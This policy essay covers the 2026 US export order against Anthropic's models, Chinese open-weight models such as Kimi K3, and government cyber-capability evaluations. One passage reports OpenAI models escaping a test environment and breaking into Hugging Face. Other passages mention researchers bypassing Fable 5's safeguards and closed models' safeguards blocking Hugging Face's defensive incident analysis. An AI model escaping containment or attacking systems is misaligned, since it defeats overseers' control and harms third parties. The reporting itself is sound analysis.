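### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and they feared that hackers would do the same. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide.

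Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with fair and transparent procedures.

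The Commerce Department soon eased its controls. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 would return gradually and Mythos 5 would go first to US organisations.

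The legal dispute was about what a customer of a hosted model receives. The customer sends questions over the internet and gets only the model's answers, not its weights. A deemed export requires a "release", and BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS, in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, did not consider remote use of cloud software an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

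Commerce's best reply is distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory that asks enough questions can reproduce some of a model's ability without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that a single answer might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. It also relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. Commerce therefore had a weak case for restricting ordinary customers, and a better one for restricting foreign engineers who handle the weights.

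Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and the suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether access is an export.

The shutdown was good publicity for open models, which nobody can switch off. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as free of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the letter, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and marketing. Developers were already shifting towards Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

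### Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which one independent index ranked third among all models and another ranked second. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. American officials now faced an open model that was close to the best closed ones and came from a developer outside their jurisdiction.

The gap between open and closed models depends on the skill. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also had the models attack simulated computer networks. In one simulation, "The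 Last Ones", models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, AISI then found a closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

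Open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the four, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

A gap in months says little about the size of the gap in ability, because progress is uneven. AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests that K3 had not. Its results were:

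- **Software flaws:** Given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. On the benchmark's overall score, which also rewards partial progress, K3 got 32% and GLM-5.2 got 24%.
- **Network attack:** K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

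The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulation was easier than real networks because it had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Criminals using them would have to get past the safeguards, whereas K3 attempted every attack despite its own. K3's disadvantage as a criminal's tool is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

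K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, so its release added something to what anyone could already download, meeting NTIA's third condition for marginal risk. It is harder to say whether it added enough to justify a restriction, because the government had never set a threshold. Four to seven months is also very short for NTIA's "policymaking runway".

### What Washington could restrict

Some officials had wanted to act against Chinese open models before K3. In 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, they considered four measures:

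1. Commerce would add several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need special licences.
2. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish a warning about the laboratories.
3. An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
4. Commerce would restrict the models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

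Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. K3 revived the effort, and by then some of those colleagues had left.

In late July, the administration's public position stopped short of a ban. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for such conduct, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. How much distillation contributed to K3's performance is disputed. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted distillation could account for it, even though his employer had good reason to complain of copying.

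An Entity List designation would not have stopped anyone from downloading K3. It requires a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to the listed company, while a download moves a file in the other direction. A listing could block American access to a laboratory's models only indirectly, if it scared off customers and hosting companies, although Axios reported that it would effectively cut off access. Commerce put Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, on the list, and the company has continued to publish models that Americans download. A listing can, however, make it harder for a company to buy chips for its next model.

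Treasury sanctions could do somewhat more. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Sanctions could bar large American cloud companies from signing. They would have much less effect on someone who already had K3's weights, and American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model.

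Restricting domestic use requires other legal powers. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies Commerce's programme for securing information technology supply chains as the most promising. Commerce could use it to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese servers. It used the programme in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. Such a rule would address the risk that K3 writes insecure code for an American business, but it would not stop hackers abroad from using the model or remove copies already on private machines.

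None of these proposals appears to have become a restriction on published weights. BIS's November rule on remote access to chips did not cover published weights.

A US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary programme in which developers show officials their most advanced models before launch. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, including American ones such as Meta's. MacCarthy thinks it should cover them. The case is strong, because a bad test result is of little use once the weights are out. The joint test of K3 shows that officials can work fast enough. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the announcement and four days before the weights came out, though they had no power to delay Moonshot.

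### Who gains from openness

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can control or easily trace modified copies. But it opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses. Google and OpenAI signed later, leaving Anthropic the most prominent company outside the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

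An incident that month supports the letter's point about defence. OpenAI was testing models with their safeguards turned off when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack code. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Developers of closed models could partly solve this problem by loosening restrictions for vetted defenders. But running GLM-5.2 locally also kept Hugging Face's sensitive data on its own machines, an advantage those developers could not match as easily.

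Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July. He denied having sought a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he rejected the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using common materials, while vaccinating a population takes years. The Hugging Face case doesn't resolve that concern, because defenders can often repair a software flaw within days. The balance between attack and defence probably differs between fields, so evidence from hacking isn't enough to decide policy for biology.

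Amodei also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the people likely to misuse them, who are not legitimate American businesses. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI for its own army and police, and such a model might never be public. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

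The chip controls are the most practical of the three against a developer like Moonshot, because they work before there are any weights to copy. This fits Khawam's view that export controls on open models depend on finding the right chokepoint. An American law mandating testing could bind American developers and perhaps the companies that host models in the United States, but Moonshot could still publish an untested model from Beijing. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global, and hoped that China would agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons.

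Both sides had a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, and those models compete with the closed ones Anthropic sells access to. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. That accusation does not fit Amodei's stated position well, because he opposed the ban that would have protected Anthropic most directly. Stricter chip controls would still hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, however.

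Another argument against a ban is that it would leave the rest of the world choosing among Chinese models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who publish models that meet set standards of performance and safety, to be paid only on delivery. This could give users a safer alternative, but the dangerous models would stay online, and criminals would have no reason to prefer the safer ones. The plan also assumes that someone can build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

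### China's own restrictions

American opponents of restrictions often say that Chinese developers will publish their models regardless of what the United States does. That became less certain during 2026. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

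Ten days later, President Xi Jinping called for countries to "encourage open source and openness". Many took this as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi gave equal weight to security and control in the same speech. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop releases, because the government already monitors the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a likelier trigger. By August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw officials converging on a tiered system in which developers could publish basic models freely, the most advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

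On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft's tests for large models include 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure as in 4E091. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), they also include having at least two trillion parameters or ranking in the global top ten on certain assessments. The ranking test could cover a strong model trained with relatively little computing, which 4E091 would not have covered, but the draft does not specify which rankings count.

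Like 4E091, the draft does not cover customers who use a model over the internet, and it also excludes technology that is already public. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry offers "simplified licensing" for open-source exports. This implies that a developer may need permission before publishing a restricted model for the first time, which American law does not require. If Beijing strictly enforced such a requirement, it could block a future model like K3 before its release.

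Other countries also have a lot at stake. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Alibaba's open Qwen models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines how tighter Chinese rules would affect governments that want AI under their own control. These governments would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but they could lose access to better ones. A country that chose open models after Anthropic's shutdown would have avoided a sudden cut-off but would depend on Beijing for upgrades.

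Beijing has shown that it can restrict open models but has not yet done so, as The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued a week after the draft appeared. Public comments on the draft were due by 15 November. In the meantime, Z.ai released the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for anyone to download.
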